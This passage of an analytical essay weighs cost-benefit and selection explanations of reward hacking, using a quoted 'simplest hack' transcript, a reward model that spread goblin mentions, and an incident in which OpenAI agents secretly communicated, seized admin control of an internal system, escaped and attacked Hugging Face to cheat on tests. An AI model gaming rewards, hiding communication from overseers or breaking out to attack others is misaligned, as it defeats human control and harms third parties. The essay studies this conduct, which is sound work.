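There are also records of what models wrote while training rewarded them for gaming. In one passage that Rogero quotes, an OpenAI model whose program kept running out of time looked for the "simplest hack" and found a way to skip the work. Such passages suggest that some models compare routes by difficulty. But people chose these passages because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how often models do this.

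### The goblins

In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT started to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the cause was a reward model meant to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that did not. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to fine-tune new models, which learned to do the same.

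A model's habit of mentioning goblins is hard to explain as a calculation, because a mention saves no effort and the model can still do all the work the user asked for. The replicator equation explains the habit's spread by a small difference in reward alone. Suppose 0.5% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and a mention earns 0.2 more than an otherwise identical answer. Over ten units of training time, the odds of a mention grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The habit compounds if each new model starts by copying the last one's answers and then trains on the same reward.

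| Model | Answers that mention a goblin |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5% |
| First | 3.6% |
| Second | 22% |
| Third | 67% |

A designer who tested the first model would probably have noticed nothing unusual. These invented numbers illustrate why a preference too weak to matter in one round of training can become obvious after several.

The as-if reading of the cost-benefit rule fits the first part of this case well. A mention uses a few tokens and earned a bonus, so mentions should become more common. OpenAI could observe the bonus by comparing scores on similar answers, which makes the case a fair test of the third prediction, that gaming follows what the grader rewards.

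The literal reading fits the evidence less well. A model that mentioned goblins in order to earn the bonus would have no reason to mention them where there was no bonus. But the habit also reached new models through fine-tuning on earlier models' answers, which teaches a model to imitate and does not require it to know that a reward model once rewarded mentions of goblins. A defender could count successful imitation as a benefit too, but "benefit" would then mean whatever training makes more common, and no evidence could count against the rule.

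### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, along with several other victims. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been assigned. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI did not know until the system crashed in early July. It removed their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the agents had found a new way to communicate, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet.

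Unlike a student who copies homework to save time, these agents took on what looks like far more work than an ordinary test would need, and they continued after losing their first channel. This would be a clear counterexample to the view that gaming means avoiding effort.

The inequality can still hold when gaming is hard, as long as gaming has the greater net benefit. Without a length penalty or discounting, even a long attack does not reduce an agent's reward. If the tests were also very hard to pass honestly, even a small chance of finding a way around them would be worth taking. Whether this describes OpenAI's agents depends on how the company rewarded them.

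The coordination is harder to explain. When agents share what they find, each one's work mostly benefits the others, so economists would expect a self-interested agent to leave the work to them. Suppose 100 agents would each gain 1 if the group succeeded, and one agent's help raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. That help gains the group 0.5 but the agent only 0.005. With the length penalty from the earlier coding example, 0.0001 per token, a self-interested agent should spend no more than 50 tokens on helping. Sustained cooperation therefore suggests that effort carried almost no penalty, that the agents valued the group's success, or that they were not weighing their own gains at all.

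Selection during training is a simple version of the last possibility. OpenAI kept training its models while they were exploiting its system together, so any reward they earned from this would have strengthened both their cooperation and their search for weaknesses. *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want* interprets the attack similarly, arguing that an AI system seems to pursue the objective in its prompt but actually runs a policy that training selected for scoring well.

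The agents found a new channel after OpenAI closed the old one, so a narrow habit cannot fully explain their behavior. Training must have strengthened something fairly general, something like a tendency to look for ways around obstacles. An agent with that tendency has to search, plan and discard plans that fail, so the selection account and the literal cost-benefit account describe much the same agent. Hacker-Opus, the Claude model that Anthropic trained on environments it could game, also went on to attack systems for a high score, but only in simulations.

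### Does the account rule anything out?

A defender of the cost-benefit account can explain both cases by saying that goblins spread because they had almost no downside, and that the agents went ahead with the attack because the benefit outweighed the effort. But if the defender infers the size of the benefit from the agents' pursuit of it, the account could have explained their giving up after an hour equally well. A loose version of the selection account has the same problem, because its defenders can always say that training must have strengthened whatever the agent later did.

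Separate measurements of reward make the account partly testable in both cases. For the goblins, the account rules out a lasting rise in mentions if the reward model scores creature-free answers just as highly, unless the model copied the habit from elsewhere. OpenAI's comparison of similar answers could have found equal scores but did not. For the attack, the account rules out long cooperative efforts by agents that are penalized for every token and rewarded only for their own scores. Checking this would require the training run's reward settings and a record of the rewards each agent received. If the settings included a substantial length penalty, that would count against the literal account.

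The surveys rule out the version of the economic account in which a task's payoffs alone determine how often an agent games it. Nine agents gamed one task at rates from zero to 100%, and a single model's rate varied as much with its harness. The remaining versions let gaming depend on what an agent notices, believes and has learned to value, each of which needs to be measured separately.

Incident records could supply some evidence of how agents respond when an exploit stops working. When OpenAI removed its agents' access in early July and went on training, it closed a route to high reward without announcing any other change, much as an experimenter would. Logs from the days before the agents found a new channel would show how they responded. If the agents were weighing their options, the logs should show them turning to honest work wherever it then earned the most reward. If they had a narrow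 habit of using the closed route, they should still have been trying it. If they had a general habit of looking for exploits, the logs should show them searching for another, even on tasks they could have done honestly.
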